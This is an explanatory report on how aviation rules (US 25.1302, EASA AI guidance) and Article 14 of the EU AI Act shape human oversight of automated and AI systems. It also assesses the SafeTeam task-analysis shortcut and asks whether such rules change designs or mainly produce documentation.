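Companies must follow the law even if they choose not to use readiness levels. The texts that matter most for machines of this kind are section 25.1302 of the US airworthiness rules, published in the government's online code (eCFR) as *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*; guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA); and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

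| Text | Status in December 2026 | What the developer must do | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.1302 | In force since 2013 | Show that trained crews can safely do every task the equipment is for, and that its behaviour is predictable and lets them intervene | Airlines train the crews, and pilots remain responsible for their manual flying skill |
| EASA guidance | Anticipates future rules and isn't binding | Design the system to share its picture of the situation, explain itself, ask for cross-checks and accept a refusal | Pilots and controllers accept or reject its proposals |
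| Article 14 | Adopted in 2024, but not yet applicable to high-risk systems | Build the system so that people can understand, monitor, override and safely stop it | The organisation using it appoints competent overseers, with the training and authority to act |

The aviation rule requires a manufacturer to show that equipment is safe to use both by itself and in combination with the other systems on the flight deck. The information and controls must suit the urgency and frequency of the crew's tasks. As far as practicable, the equipment must help the crew manage errors reasonably expected in service. The rule excludes lapses in manual flying skill and errors due to malice, recklessness or threats of violence.

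One clause requires equipment to keep the crew aware of the effects of their own actions, where safety depends on this. It fits automation less well, because the surprises that Sarter and Woods studied often came from changes that no pilot had commanded. Those changes fall under the rule's broader requirements for necessary information and predictable behaviour, but the rule doesn't specify how predictable the behaviour must be.

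EASA's guidance, published in March 2024, deals much more directly with machines that act by themselves. It distinguishes cooperation, in which the machine follows a fixed division of tasks, from collaboration, in which the person and the machine can change plans and swap tasks. Most of its teaming objectives concern collaboration. For example, a developer should design the system to detect a poor strategy, propose a better one with reasons, and respond properly if the person rejects it. If something breaks, the system should identify the problem and describe what the crew will lose.

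According to the advice on timing, an AI system that can lower the landing gear should inform the crew before doing so, because the change affects how the aircraft flies. Explanations should be short in an emergency, with more detail available on request.

Other objectives are harder to defend, such as having the system detect a user's poor decisions in a time-critical situation and alert the user. Stress in the user's voice is one of the suggested clues. Such an alert would interrupt people when they are busiest, and it would help only if the machine were right about the mistake. The guidance calls for "sufficient time" to act on the machine's suggestion, but developers have to work out how many seconds that is.

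EASA describes these objectives as a first set, not definitive guidance. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a new issue that would extend them to operations where the human is remote or absent, with comments due by 12 August. Separately, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that a second proposal was due in 2026.

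The AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the law that July to delay them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The infusion agent would probably fall in the second group, as part of a medical device. Aircraft are a special case because the Act's requirements apply to them through aviation law, which is why EASA is writing its own specifications.

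Under Article 14, the developer builds in oversight measures where technically feasible and identifies any others that the organisation using the system should put in place. The developer could use these other measures to pass a design problem on to that organisation. If the infusion agent's screen hides a rising dose, for example, the developer might tell doctors in the manual to check the dose every five minutes. Before buying, a hospital should find out how many such measures there are and how much of the doctor's time they take.

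### The SafeTeam shortcut

A small company may have nobody who can turn such general demands into a design. SafeTeam, a European aviation research project, wrote a simplified method for people with little or no human-factors experience. The stated aim is to get "80% of the results for 20% of the cost".

In the first phase, the team draws the present job as a tree of tasks and subtasks, no more than four or five levels deep, with a colour for each person or machine. It labels each lowest-level task as gathering information, analysing it, deciding or acting. In the second phase, the team redraws the tree with the new machine in it, following seven principles. These include sharing status and intentions, keeping the machine directable and giving the operator a reasonable workload. The team then copies the new and changed tasks into a table and notes which other tasks each one affects. In the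 third phase, it goes through a list of questions for each type of task and adds the risks and possible remedies to the table.

One example is an assistant that predicts when an aircraft's approach to the runway will become unstable. The table lists speed and path monitoring as affected tasks, even though the pilots still do them. A team that looked only at the tasks it was automating could easily have missed this.

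The method's second phase has a weak point. When a machine takes over a task, the team changes the card's colour but not the task, which is close to the substitution myth. For the infusion controller, "count drops" would change from the doctor's colour to the machine's. The team later asks whether the change removes any useful side effects, which could reveal what the doctor would lose, but only if someone in the room already knew.

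The shortcut leaves out several other things:

- The tree shows which tasks run in order or in parallel but not how many minutes they take, so it can miss several tasks bunching together when the clamp comes off.
- The guide explains how to interview people but only mentions watching them work. The project's own researchers visited air traffic control centres in Sweden and France.
- It mainly suits changes to an existing system and may need adapting for an entirely new one.
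- It doesn't cover detailed screen design, and SafeTeam warns that it can't ensure safety by itself.

SafeTeam refined the method with two aviation projects but didn't compare its results with a full analysis, so the 80% is an untested goal. The method is still a good first pass for a company that would otherwise do nothing, and the completed table shows where a few days of a specialist's time would be most useful.

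### Do rules change designs or produce documents?

There is good evidence that a rule can change what equipment is in a cockpit. The United States made the ground proximity warning system, which warns pilots that they are about to fly into terrain, compulsory in 1974, and SafeTeam credits it with dramatically reducing such accidents since then. Navigation and training also improved over those decades, so the system may not account for the whole reduction. But airlines did install it, and inspectors could check that it was there.

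Rules about coordination are harder to enforce because an inspector can't judge predictability by looking at a panel. The Department of Transportation's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* says 25.1302 is meant to minimise crew errors that come from design, but this stated aim doesn't show how many errors the rule has prevented. Rules can also encourage worse design choices, as when Boeing avoided changes to the 737 MAX that might have required simulator training.

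Early signs from the AI Act support the view that rules mainly produce documents. Companies that follow its official technical standards will be presumed to comply, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, which covers the developer's quality management. Quality management can improve a design, but it consists largely of procedures and records. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the 2026 changes to the Act more cosmetic than real and thinks the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems.

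Parts of Article 14 would also be easy to satisfy on paper. A developer could add an off switch to meet the requirement for a way to stop the system, and put a warning in the manual to address over-reliance. The requirement that overseers be able to detect anomalies is more promising, because the obvious way to prove they can is to test them with some. These duties don't yet apply, so it is unknown whether regulators will insist on that proof.

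EASA seems aware of the danger. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and that its themes work best together, not as separate checklists. It suggested that regulators ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. A developer could answer with a written paragraph or a simulator test, and the rule will change designs only if the regulator refuses to accept the paragraph.

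A recognised test method would make that easier. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Proposed Standard* would cover how well people and AI systems perform together and how the AI affects human performance. It is still a proposal, but a hospital can write the 50-second test into a purchase contract now, without waiting until August 2028.
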